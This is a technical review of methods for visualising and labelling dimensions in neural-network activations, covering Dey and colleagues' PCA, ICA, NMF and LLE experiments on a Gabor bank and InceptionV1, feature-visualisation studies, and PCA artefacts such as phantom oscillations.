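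The other choice was to apply a small random affine transformation, such as a slight shift, rotation or change of size, at every step. If a fine pattern produces the right activations only when it lines up exactly with the pixels, a shift removes its effect, so the optimisation settles on patterns that still work after small movements. Dey and colleagues followed earlier practice and did not report a comparison without the transformations. They noted that pixel-by-pixel optimisation might work better on networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors.

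Many images can match a target about equally well, and these choices help determine which one the judge sees. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) raise this as a general concern about optimised images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Researchers add constraints because unconstrained images look noisy, but the features a network responds to might be imperceptible to people, in which case an image could look clear because of the constraints.

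### What cosine similarity leaves out

The formula divides by the lengths of both vectors, so it ignores how strong the activations are. In the toy layer with two units, A and B, a vertical edge gives activations of (8, 2) at full contrast and (4, 1) at half contrast. The two vectors point in the same direction. If the target is (4, 1), three ways of comparing it with the activations from four edges give these results:

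| Edge | Activations | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, contrast 0.5 | (4, 1) | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertical, contrast 1 | (8, 2) | 34 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Diagonal, contrast 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 12.5 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Diagonal, contrast 1 | (5, 5) | 25 | 0.86 | 4.1 |

Only the distance identifies the exact match. Cosine similarity is highest at the right tilt but is the same for every contrast. The dot product, the usual measure for maximising activation in a given direction, ranks even a strong diagonal edge above the exact match. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity to put more emphasis on the angle. This penalises the wrong tilt more heavily, but it still scores strong activations above those of the right strength.

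This can hide a whole tuning dimension. The toy layer's sum axis follows contrast, and its points run from (2.5, 2.5) to (5, 5). All 32 targets have the same direction, so the best image by cosine similarity is the same at every point. A judge would see no change along an axis that carries 29 per cent of the variance. The same happens on any axis parallel to the average activation vector and on every NMF axis, which may be one reason Dey and colleagues saw no meaningful variation in their NMF images. Other PCA and ICA axes are less affected, because the targets along them change direction as well as length.

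### Matching a point with patches of photographs

Dey, Taylor and colleagues describe the group's later method in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). They choose the target vectors in the same way, then find the k image patches whose activations are nearest to each one by Euclidean distance. Each patch is the size of one receptive field, the part of an image that can affect a unit at one position. The method retrieves these patches from existing images, without using an optimiser to alter them.

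They also record the activations before the layer's nonlinear function, where negative values are normal. So a negative value in a rebuilt vector, like the one PCA produced in the hidden-sources example, no longer makes a target impossible by itself.

In *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, Dey (2021) calls the new method "simple and greatly improved" and says it makes every layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, accessible to study. A later test, in which judges had to tell correctly ordered rows of patches from shuffled ones, gives the method some support, but it did not compare the patches with optimised images.

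Matching a point isolates one axis better than maximising activation along it. For principal components, which are perpendicular, the squared distance between a patch and a target on component k is

(t − sₖ)² + Σ sⱼ²

where t is the target's score, sₖ is the patch's score on component k, and the sum runs over the patch's scores on all the other components. A close match must have the right score on the chosen axis and nearly average scores on all the others. A search for the highest sₖ ignores the second term, so the patches it finds may be extreme in several ways at once.

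In the toy layer, the edge with the highest score on the difference axis is a vertical edge at full contrast, which also has the highest possible score on the sum axis. Someone who sees only this edge cannot tell whether the difference axis concerns tilt, contrast or both. If we instead choose the edge that best matches the last point on the difference axis, where the score on the sum axis is average, we get a vertical edge with a contrast of about 0.82. This is closer to the example's average contrast of 0.75, so matching removes much of the unwanted change in contrast.

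The second term can also outweigh the first. Suppose a layer has 64 components, each with a variance of 1, and the target has a score of 3 on one component and average scores on the rest. A patch that matches the score of 3 but has typical variation on the other 63 components has a squared distance of about 63. A patch with average scores on every component has a squared distance of 9, so it counts as the better match. Real layers are usually less extreme because a few components carry much of the variance. But on an axis with little variance, the nearest patches may barely show the intended change. Many single units can have the same problem if researchers visualise them this way.

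### Targets that no input can produce

The last point on the toy layer's difference axis is (6.75, 0.75). No edge in the example can produce it, because unit A's activation is never more than four times unit B's. The procedure builds this target by combining the highest score on the difference axis with average contrast, but that score came from an edge at full contrast, and the layer cannot produce it at average contrast.

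Holding all other scores at their average can cause the same problem in a real network. For example, a colour may reach its most extreme values only in very bright patches, so a target that combines the extreme colour with average brightness may match nothing in any photograph. This mismatch is most likely at the ends of the row, where a judge expects the clearest evidence.

An optimiser produces a picture even when the target is impossible, and the picture may contain something that never occurs in photographs. Retrieval returns the nearest real patch, which may be far from the target and may be the same patch for several points in a row. The judge cannot recognise either failure by looking at the pictures. A researcher could detect both by running each picture through the network and printing its scores on all the axes beside it, along with its distance from the target.

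Another solution is to start from real activations, as the activation atlas does by averaging similar vectors. This keeps the targets nearer to the data, although an average may not match any input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that such a display can show only what the sampled images contain.

### Ranking, generating and editing images

The simplest alternative is to sort photographs by their scores on an axis and show some from each part of the range. Every picture is then a real input, but nothing holds the other attributes fixed. If an attribute often accompanies the one that drives the axis, it will appear throughout the row, as clocks did among the photographs that activated the curve detectors.

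In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) studied this bias in features that sparse autoencoders had found in two vision networks. First, they gave a language model the five images that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to explain the feature. They also used steering, in which they gave the network a blank white image, added the feature's direction to its internal activations and asked the connected language model what it saw. For one feature, the five images produced the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", whereas steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with small, dark berries.

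They then examined the 300 features for which the two methods' scores on one test differed most. In the network from InternVL3, highlighting the active regions of the photographs changed a background explanation to an animal explanation in 125 cases, while covering the inactive regions instead did so in only 19. Because they chose features on which the methods disagreed, these figures do not measure how common the bias is overall.

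Overall, photographs produced better explanations than steering did for InternVL3. To test an explanation, Ferrando and colleagues generated images from it and calculated how often these activated the feature more strongly than random photographs did. Steering alone scored 0.655, where 0.5 is chance, and the two versions based on photographs scored 0.768 and 0.775. Combining photographs with steering raised the scores to 0.823 and 0.833. The photographs evidently contain information that steering misses, though they also add misleading context.

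GANSpace (Härkönen et al., 2020) produces the pictures with an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of layers. GANSpace collects internal vectors from many runs of the generator and applies PCA to them. Adding a multiple of one component to a picture's vector and running the remaining layers produces the changed picture, so there is no need to search for an image that matches a target. However, a large enough step can still move the vector outside the region that the generator handles well, and the axes come from the generator, not from the classifier that a researcher may want to understand.

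Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, note that using a classifier's concepts in a generator often requires separate training for each type of representation. Their own method edits an existing photograph. It uses two image networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, that divide a picture into patches and keep a vector for each. A sparse autoencoder finds features in these vectors, and a separate decoder can turn the vectors back into a picture. To amplify or suppress one feature, Gu and colleagues change a patch's vector h to

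h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where z is the feature's activation in that patch and w is its direction. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and higher values strengthen it. They add the change to the original vector because replacing that vector with the autoencoder's approximation would introduce other errors. They also edit only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation. In one example, the strongest photographs showed birds with pale tails, but the birds' poses and whether they were flying were also plausible explanations. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white.

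Here the other features keep their values from a real photograph instead of being set to their averages. The edit therefore starts from a real input, though a large edit can still produce an input unlike anything the network normally encounters.

To test whether the edited pictures help, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, to predict which of two unseen photographs activated a feature more. They used 1,000 features with five pairs each. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3 per cent when GPT-5.6-Terra was given only strongly activating photographs. Adding edited pictures raised it to 68.2 per cent, while adding weakly activating photographs instead raised it to 73.0 per cent. With all three kinds of image, accuracy was 74.8 per cent.

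When the model already had strongly and weakly activating photographs, adding edited pictures improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent. In the bird test, ordinary photographs from the low end of the range helped more than the edited pictures did. That supports showing a judge both ends of an axis, which Dey and colleagues' rows do by design.

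Gu and colleagues also checked whether the edits moved the feature's activation in the intended direction. The edits did so 64.4 per cent of the time for features of individual patches, and 87.0 per cent of the time for features of the vector that summarises the whole image, which they changed by editing several patch features together. An edit can therefore change a picture in a way that is easy to describe while moving the feature's activation in the wrong direction.

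Large edits also caused problems. When Gu and colleagues edited the patches along the gradient, the direction that raises a summary feature fastest, the picture began to collapse once the edit exceeded 1 per cent of the combined length of all the patch vectors. Edits built from a limited number of patch features kept raising the response, with few reversals, up to about 20 per cent. A direction that works well for small edits may therefore work poorly at the far end of an axis.

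### Natural against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues measured how much optimised images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw optimised reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, natural ones, or none. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to choose the strongly activating one. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

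In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 ± 2 per cent with natural ones. Without reference images, they performed close to the chance level of 50 per cent. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with natural images and about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage of natural images held across most layers. In the second experiment, experts did no better than lay people, so training in reading optimised images is unlikely to close the gap.

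Both kinds of image helped participants less when they saw fewer of them. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 65 per cent for optimised images and 73 per cent for natural ones. This result is relevant to rows that show one optimised picture per point, although the neighbouring pictures in a row give a judge information that these participants did not have.

The test probably favoured natural images somewhat, because the photographs that participants chose between came from the same collection as the natural references. Participants could match a scene or an object without identifying the feature. Borowski and colleagues also chose photographs with extreme activations, to find out how well people could do at best, so the results do not show whether people can recognise intermediate points on an axis.

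A later experiment from the same laboratory used a task in which participants gained less from matching scenes. They saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which copy activated the unit more. Optimised images helped a little, and natural examples helped about as much. The clear advantage of photographs may therefore be limited to tasks that involve comparing whole images. Neither experiment supports preferring optimised images for labelling an axis.

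### Whether optimised images reflect normal processing

Even a clear picture can also mislead everyone who looks at it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that optimised images were no longer related to how the units responded to photographs. In one demonstration, they took two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one that responded to feathers and one that responded to doughnuts. They added a small classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images that appear during optimisation.

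A new unit copied the feather unit when the classifier labelled the input a photograph, and the doughnut unit when it labelled the input synthetic. Optimising an image for the new unit therefore produced doughnuts, although in photographs the unit responded to feathers and not to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues did the same for every unit in the layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

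A second method needed no classifier. Optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stayed inactive below a high threshold. This made the optimised images for all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, look almost identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

Both demonstrations require someone to tamper with the network, and Geirhos and colleagues presented them mainly as proof that such a mismatch is possible. They then looked for a mismatch in ordinary networks. If an optimised image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the activations were for optimised images and photographs of the same class, and compared the result with the similarity between photographs of the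 same class and between photographs of different classes. The network processed optimised images largely through different units from those it used for photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that optimised images can guarantee a correct understanding of a unit only if a researcher already knows a great deal about the network. The images can still be informative without that guarantee, as they were for Borowski's participants, and Geirhos and colleagues still call them useful. Researchers can also check them against other evidence. The case for the curve detectors, for example, also includes hand-sorted photographs and drawn arcs.

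This criticism applies less to Dey and colleagues' 2020 images than to most, because they match a whole activation vector instead of driving one unit as high as possible, and because the experiments covered only the first two layers. The first layer's filters act directly on the pixels, so there are no earlier activations that could differ between an optimised image and a photograph. The image may still differ from a photograph with the same first-layer activations. At a single position, the layer converts 147 pixel values (7 × 7 in three colours) into 64 activations, so many different patches give the same result. In deeper layers, an optimised image can reach the target through activations in earlier layers that photographs rarely produce. Retrieved patches avoid that risk because they are natural inputs, but they include the accompanying attributes that optimisation was supposed to remove.

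## The test on filters whose tuning was known, and on InceptionV1

A judge may see an attribute change along a row of images even if the units are not tuned to it. Dey and colleagues therefore tested their procedure on cases where they already knew the right answer. They used an artificial bank of filters whose tuning they had set themselves, and the first two layers of InceptionV1, where other researchers had already inspected the units one by one and sorted them into families.

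### The Gabor bank

The bank holds 28 Gabor filters. Each has the weights

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

where x and y measure the distance from the centre in pixels. The cosine draws the stripes and the exponential fades them out towards the edge. Dey and colleagues drew three values at random for each filter:

- frequency (1/λ), from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel
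- angle (θ), from 0 to 90 degrees
- phase (ψ), from −90 to 90 degrees, which sets where the light and dark stripes fall

Every filter has γ set to 1, which makes the patch round, and σ set to 2 pixels. The filters match the number, size and spacing of the Gabor-like filters in InceptionV1's first layer. Each covers 7 × 7 pixels and moves across the picture two pixels at a time. The weights are the same for red, green and blue, so the filters are not tuned to hue.

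Across these ranges, frequency changes a filter's weights less than angle or phase does. Two filters with frequencies of 0.2 and 0.3 but the same angle and phase have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 according to the formula, because a 7-pixel filter fits only 1.4 cycles at the lower frequency and 2.1 at the higher. The similarity is close to 0 for a vertical and a horizontal filter of middling frequency, and −1 for filters with phases of −90 and 90 degrees, because one is the exact negative of the other. The angles cover only half of the possible range, so all the diagonal filters are tuned to stripes that lean in the same direction.

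Dey and colleagues collected the bank's activations, applied each reduction method with three and then six components, and looked for the three attributes in the resulting rows of images. Each method scored the same with three components as with six, so one table row per method covers both.

| Method | Frequency | Angle | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| ICA | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| NMF | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
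| LLE | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Only ICA found all three. PCA missed angle, and NMF and LLE found nothing.

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA failed because its components, unlike ICA's, have to be perpendicular. The *FastICA* function in scikit-learn starts from the leading principal components, so with three components, ICA and PCA both choose axes within the same three-dimensional subspace. If the ICA label is right, that subspace contains an axis that follows angle, and PCA failed only because it placed its axes in the wrong directions within it.

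That is consistent with the explanation from perpendicularity, but ICA also chooses its axes for independence, whereas PCA chooses them for variance. A researcher could separate the two causes by rotating the principal components within their subspace, keeping them perpendicular, until their scores were as non-Gaussian as possible. If angle then appeared, perpendicularity would not be the cause. Repeating the test with other random banks would also help, since Dey and colleagues report results for only one.

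The table omits contrast. Doubling the contrast of a picture roughly doubles the response of every filter in the bank, so contrast probably accounts for much of the activation variance when the inputs are photographs. It should then count as a tuning dimension by Dey and colleagues' definition. They list only the attributes that differ from filter to filter, but a stimulus attribute can make activations vary even if it affects every filter in the same way. The omission didn't lower any method's score, and their images would have been poor at revealing contrast anyway, because cosine similarity ignores the strength of the activations.

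Phase is on the list but is hard to show in an optimised picture, because the objective sets the same target at every position. Neighbouring positions are two pixels apart, which is half a cycle across vertical stripes with a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel. Stripes with the right phase at one position therefore have the opposite phase at the next. The judge sees only the compromise that the optimisation produces.

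### Why the NMF images did not change

Dey and colleagues saw no meaningful variation along any NMF axis. They suggest this could be because points on these axes cannot be negative. A more specific explanation is that NMF and the matching objective do not work together, though this is an inference from the formulas and they do not report it.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF* adds no average when it rebuilds activations. If all the other scores are zero, every positive point on an axis therefore has the same direction and, under cosine similarity, the same target. If the row starts at zero, its first target has no direction at all, and the other 31 are identical. Any differences among those 31 pictures would come from the random starting image and the random shifts during optimisation. A judge would see just what Dey and colleagues describe, even if NMF had found perfect components.

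The inference depends on the other scores being zero. Dey and colleagues write that, for PCA and ICA, points near zero represent the average activation vector, which is true only if the other scores are also zero. They do not give the other scores they used for NMF. The code that built the target vectors would show them, but the paper does not print that code, though it links to an interactive notebook.

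The two explanations are related, since NMF's constraint is the reason it has no negative end, but they have different implications for the method. If the constraint itself is the problem, NMF is a poor way to find tuning dimensions. If the problem is the matching, we can't judge the components from the crosses in the table, and a different visualisation could reverse them.

The toy layer from the start shows one such change. Its two NMF components are (8, 2) for vertical edges and (2, 8) for horizontal ones. When the second score is zero, scores of 0.5 and 1 on the first component give (4, 1) and (8, 2), which point in the same direction. When the second score is 0.5, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the first component give (1, 4), (5, 5) and (9, 6). The edges that best match these directions are tilted at 90, 45 and 30 degrees, so a judge would see the edge turn. Matching by Euclidean distance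 would also give each point its own target, but along the original axis only the contrast would change.

Even the existing images could provide some evidence. Under the second explanation, each component has its own direction, so the pictures should be alike within a row but differ between rows. Comparing the rows might show that one component prefers vertical stripes and another horizontal ones.

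### Why LLE's failure is harder to interpret

By contrast, Dey and colleagues found the LLE images very different from one another, with no apparent pattern along the axis. The cause may be the step from the LLE map back to activation vectors. They do not explain how they did this, and scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.LocallyLinearEmbedding* has no inverse transform. Interpolating between neighbours can make the images change abruptly along a row. If the program instead used the activation vector of the nearest mapped input, each step along the axis could land on an unrelated patch, since that input may be far from the axis on the other coordinates.

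The map itself may also have been poor. According to scikit-learn's documentation, one of its two LLE solvers can be unstable, so it is best to try several random seeds, and the other is not recommended for large problems. Dey and colleagues do not report which solver they used or whether they ran LLE on the full sample.

A researcher could test the LLE map without converting anything back. The software can assign coordinates to new activation vectors, so the researcher could run computer-drawn stripes through the bank, rotating them in small steps, and plot each LLE coordinate against the angle. A steady curve would show that LLE had found angle and that the conversion had hidden it. Without this check, the crosses for LLE apply to reduction, conversion and optimisation together.

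### InceptionV1's first two layers

Dey and colleagues continued with only PCA and ICA. They did not try dimensionality reduction methods based on deep learning, because they wanted a method that was not sensitive to its settings.

No one had set the tuning of InceptionV1, so Dey and colleagues based their list of expected attributes on the families into which other researchers had sorted its units. In the first layer, conv2d0, those families were Gabor filters, colour-contrast units and units that fitted neither group. Dey and colleagues expected frequency, angle and phase from the Gabor filters, as in the artificial bank, and four pairs of colours from the colour-contrast units. They expected the same seven attributes in the second layer, conv2d1, and fitted 16 components to each layer (PCA-16 and ICA-16 in the table).

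| Expected attribute | conv2d0, PCA-16 | conv2d0, ICA-16 | conv2d1, PCA-16 | conv2d1, ICA-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frequency | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gabor angle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gabor phase | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Green/purple contrast | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Orange/blue contrast | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Green/red contrast | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Blue/red contrast | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

ICA matched all seven attributes in both layers, while PCA matched five in the first and six in the second. PCA found frequency but missed angle in the artificial bank, and did the opposite in InceptionV1's first layer. The requirement that PCA's components be perpendicular may explain the failures in both cases, but it does not seem to make any one attribute especially hard to find.

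Some labels are broader than the images support. In the row of images for the first ICA component of the first layer, the frequency of vertical edges increases. This row was the basis for the tick for "Gabor frequency", but it does not show whether the component also follows the frequency of horizontal or diagonal edges. Along the sixth component, dark-to-light edges become light-to-dark edges, which Dey and colleagues interpret as phase.

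The test also gives credit only for attributes on the expected list, so it can't show whether the procedure proposes tuning dimensions that nobody has noticed, as it is meant to. In the second layer, the earlier researchers had described eight families of units, but only the Gabor, complex Gabor and colour-contrast families contributed to the list. (Complex Gabor units respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is dark.) The other families included units for hatching, low frequencies and several colours at once, so an axis that followed hatching would have earned no tick.

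Neither table counts the axes that matched no expected attribute. Dey and colleagues include only the rows that they interpreted as one of the seven expected attributes, so if each attribute matches one of the 16 components, nine axes are left out. The tables also do not show how much variance each matched axis accounts for, although a tuning dimension must by definition account for much of it.

They describe both results as correct identifications, and Dey repeats this in his 2021 thesis. For the artificial bank, the list of attributes at least comes from the formula that generated the filters. For InceptionV1, a tick means that a judge who looked at an axis agreed with the people who had looked at the units and sorted them into families. Those people called the families ad hoc and had spent only a few minutes each on many of the units. Agreement with them is encouraging, but it doesn't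 test whether a label predicts an axis's values on new images.

### Confirmation bias and the missing control

The people who judged the images had also drawn up the list of attributes. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that looking for an expected attribute "introduces the danger of confirmation bias". They do not report using a second judge or hiding from the judge which method had produced a row.

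The same expectations also influenced how the procedure was designed. Dey and colleagues compared versions of their method by checking the results against the attributes they had hypothesised, and they chose how to sample and draw the images partly by how interpretable the pictures looked. Both are sensible ways to develop a method, but the final scores come from the same layers and the same list of attributes, so they are not an independent test of the settings that did best in the comparison.

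The most serious gap is that nobody judged rows from random axes. The filters in the Gabor bank differ only in frequency, angle and phase. Moving along any axis changes which filters should be active, so almost any change in the picture will involve at least one of these attributes. A smooth row from a meaningless axis could easily show stripes that turn a little as they become finer, and a judge who wanted to find angle might mark that row as showing it.

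The number of rows matters too. Suppose that a row from a random axis has a 10 per cent chance of looking like any particular attribute to a judge searching for it. This figure is made up, because measuring it would require the missing control. If the rows are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 will seem to match is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. A judge would then find an average of 5.7 of the seven attributes, which is about what PCA scored, and would find all seven nearly a quarter of the time. If the chance for each row were 20 per cent, the average would rise to 6.8.

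By the same reasoning, the result for ICA with three components on the Gabor bank is less likely to be due to chance. With only three rows, each attribute has a 27 per cent chance of a false match, so the chance of falsely matching all three is about 2 per cent. Even if each row had a 20 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of matching all three would be only 12 per cent. The Gabor test is therefore better evidence for ICA than the perfect scores on InceptionV1, although it covers fewer attributes and a much simpler set of units.

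The crosses are evidence that Dey and colleagues did not simply find whatever they were looking for. They knew that the bank was tuned to angle but did not see angle in any of the six PCA rows, and they gave NMF and LLE no ticks. But the NMF and LLE rows can't replace a test on random axes, because the NMF images hardly changed and the LLE images changed erratically. A random axis with the same inverse transform as PCA or ICA would give a gradual change from one pattern to another, which is much easier to mistake for an attribute.

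A suitable control for ICA would change only the step that makes ICA different:

1. Whiten the activations as ICA does, apply a random rotation in place of the one that makes the scores independent, and undo the whitening. The resulting axes lie in the same subspace and have uncorrelated scores, but nothing has aligned them with possible sources.
2. Produce rows of images for these axes with the same optimiser. Use the same range of scores, in standard deviations, for every axis. ICA looks for scores with unusual distributions, often with rare extreme values, so its rows would otherwise tend to run further from the average and could look more striking for that reason alone.
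3. Mix the random rows with the ICA and PCA rows and remove all the labels. Ask at least two people who have not seen the list of attributes to describe what changes in each row.
4. Have someone who does not know where the rows came from compare the descriptions with the list, and count how many attributes each set of axes matches.

Repeating this with 19 random sets would give a test. If ICA's axes were no better than random ones, ICA would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19. If random sets often reached seven out of seven, the list would be too easy to match, and the comparison would need a finer measure, such as how closely each description fits.

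This control would show whether the reduction finds more recognisable attributes than chance does, but not whether the labels are right. The Gabor bank allows a direct check of the labels. A program can draw stripes at every combination of frequency, angle, phase and contrast, run them through the filters and compute each axis's scores. It can then calculate how much of the variance in those scores comes from each attribute, as was done for the six edges in the toy layer. If most of the variance on an axis labelled "angle" came from frequency, the label would be wrong however clear the images looked.

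### Human time and deeper layers

Dey and colleagues estimate that labelling takes two minutes per axis. At that rate, labelling the 36 axes for the Gabor bank and the 64 for InceptionV1 took a little over three hours, and a second judge would have added about three more. Labelling 19 random sets of 16 axes for one layer of InceptionV1 would take one person about ten hours. The time needed is therefore significant, but not a large obstacle to running a control on layers of this size.

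Dey and colleagues expected more difficulty deeper in the network. The layers after the second have at least 192 units, three times as many as the first, and would probably need more axes to describe them. At one axis per unit, a single judge would spend more than six hours on a layer of 192 units. Time concerned them less than the fact that deeper units respond to more varied and complex things. This makes it unclear what the tuning dimensions of those layers should be, and they write that any evaluation by eye is therefore very uncertain. A judge would have no short list of expected dimensions to check against, which removes one source of confirmation bias but also the only standard by which they scored InceptionV1.

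One remedy they propose is to measure which concepts each axis corresponds to, using Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked concepts such as objects, textures and colours. This would replace the judge's impression with a number that others could reproduce. However, it could recognise only concepts that someone had marked, so an axis that corresponded to anything else would get the nearest available label or none.

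## Attributes that one straight axis cannot carry

Each row of images in Dey and colleagues' procedure follows a straight line through activation space. Labelling the row with one attribute makes sense if changing that attribute also moves the activations along a straight or nearly straight line. Changing the angle of a bar can't do this over the full range of angles, because turning the bar through 180 degrees returns it to its original orientation.

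### Eight units tuned to angle

Suppose that a layer has eight units whose preferred angles θᵢ are 0, 22.5, 45 and so on up to 157.5 degrees, where 0 is vertical. The response of unit i to a bar at angle θ is

aᵢ = 1 + cos 2(θ − θᵢ)

The factor of 2 makes the response repeat every 180 degrees, and the 1 keeps it from going negative. Expanding the cosine gives

aᵢ = 1 + cos 2θᵢ cos 2θ + sin 2θᵢ sin 2θ

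so the bar's angle affects the layer only through two numbers, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The activation vectors have eight coordinates but lie in a plane, on a circle of radius 2. At its centre is the average activation vector, in which every unit has an activation of 1.

If all angles are equally common, every direction in this plane has a variance of 2, and every direction perpendicular to the plane has a variance of 0. The top two eigenvalues tie, so PCA may return any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane. One valid pair gives the scores s₁ = 2 cos 2θ and s₂ = 2 sin 2θ:

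| Bar | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical (0°) | 2 | 0 |
| Diagonal (45°) | 0 | 2 |
| Horizontal (90°) | −2 | 0 |
| Other diagonal (135°) | 0 | −2 |

A row of images along the first component runs from the vertical bar to the horizontal one through the centre of the circle, not through 45 degrees. At the centre, all eight units are equally active, as they might be for a round spot. An optimiser would show vertical bars fading into a pattern with no direction, then horizontal bars emerging from it.

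Retrieving real patches wouldn't help. The squared distance between a target with score t and a bar at angle θ is t² − 4t cos 2θ + 4, so the vertical bar is nearest when t is positive and the horizontal bar is nearest when t is negative. A row of 32 evenly spaced points would show 16 vertical bars followed by 16 horizontal ones.

A judge would reasonably label this row "horizontal against vertical" and the second "one diagonal against the other". Neither label is "angle", although angle is the layer's only tuning dimension and accounts for all of its variance. The labels also depend on the sample. Another sample might give components rotated by 45 degrees within the plane, and the first row would then contrast bars at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees. If the photographs contain more vertical and horizontal bars than diagonal ones, cos 2θ will come first, but because of the photographs rather than any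 bias in the units.

ICA does no better, because it looks for independent scores and here s₁² + s₂² always equals 4, so each score limits the other. The circle remains a circle after whitening. The whitened score along any direction in the plane is √2 cos(2θ − α), where α depends on the direction, and its kurtosis is −1.5 for every α. No other measure of non-Gaussianity can distinguish the directions either, because the scores have the same distribution in all of them. The axes FastICA returns therefore depend on its random starting point and small irregularities in the sample. Varying the contrast turns the circle into a cone, but a cone also looks the same after any rotation about its axis.

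### The same axis with half the angles

If the bars shown to the same eight units range only from 0 to 90 degrees, the activation vectors form a half circle. The first component points in the same direction as before and carries 84 per cent of the variance. Over this range cos 2θ falls steadily, so each score belongs to only one angle.

However, the average activation vector now lies inside the arc, and the bar nearest to it is the one at 45 degrees. Retrieving the nearest bar for each point along the row gives angles from about 16 to 74 degrees, so a judge would write "angle". The same direction in activation space gets two different labels only because the inputs differ.

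The 2020 Gabor bank resembles this second case. Its filters cover only half of the possible angles, so the strongest responses probably form an open arc. ICA succeeded with angle in that bank, but this is not evidence that it would succeed with filters covering all 180 degrees.

Phase is also circular, repeating every 360 degrees, and the row that Dey and colleagues labelled "phase" in InceptionV1 fits the full-circle pattern. Its dark-to-light and light-to-dark ends are opposite points on the circle. The phases halfway between them, which have a light or dark line in the centre instead of an edge, may need a separate axis.

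### Hue

Hue runs from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Three numbers describe a patch of uniform colour, and setting brightness aside leaves a plane with grey in the middle and the hues arranged around it. A straight axis from green to purple crosses grey and misses both the blues and the reds, so a fair label for it would be "green against purple", not "hue".

Four of the seven attributes that Dey and colleagues expected in InceptionV1 were colour pairs of this kind. A plane has only two independent directions, so for any one spatial arrangement of colours, at least two of the four contrasts must be combinations of the others. Some of the ticks may repeat the same two dimensions of colour, unless the rows also differed in how the colours were arranged.

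A similar shape appears in a language model trained only on text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for text about colours. The points lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along its other dimension.

### Waves from data that merely vary smoothly

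The half circle also has a second component, which carries the other 16 per cent of the variance. Its score is highest for the diagonal bar and lowest for the vertical and horizontal bars. It arises because angle moves the activations along a curved path, and PCA needs a second straight axis to account for the bend. The component doesn't represent a second attribute, but a judge who saw diagonal bars at one end and a mixture of vertical and horizontal bars at the other would probably still give it a label.

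Longer and more winding paths produce a series of these components. When the similarity between two inputs depends only on how far apart they are along some continuum, such as time or position, the table of similarities has the same value along each diagonal. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, exactly if the continuum is a loop and approximately if it has ends. Slow waves come first because smooth data change mostly slowly. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that PCA returns oscillating components from smooth or shifted signals that contain no oscillation. Shinn named these patterns phantom oscillations.

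A random walk gives an extreme example, because nothing drives it at all. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) takes 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and applies PCA to the path. The score on component k at step t of n closely follows a multiple of

cos(πkt/n)

The variance of the kth component is proportional to 1/k², so the first component accounts for about 61 per cent of the total and the second for about 15. Plotting these two components against each other produces a smooth arch that looks like a process with a beginning, a middle and an end.

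Random shifts have the same effect. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) makes a vector from 50 random numbers, each repeated five times, then makes 1,000 randomly shifted copies of it. PCA on the copies returns sine and cosine waves, though the original vector is a jagged series of steps.

Geneticists once interpreted gradients and waves like these in maps of human genetic variation as traces of particular migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that PCA produces similar patterns from spatial data in general, so the waves need not reflect any migration.

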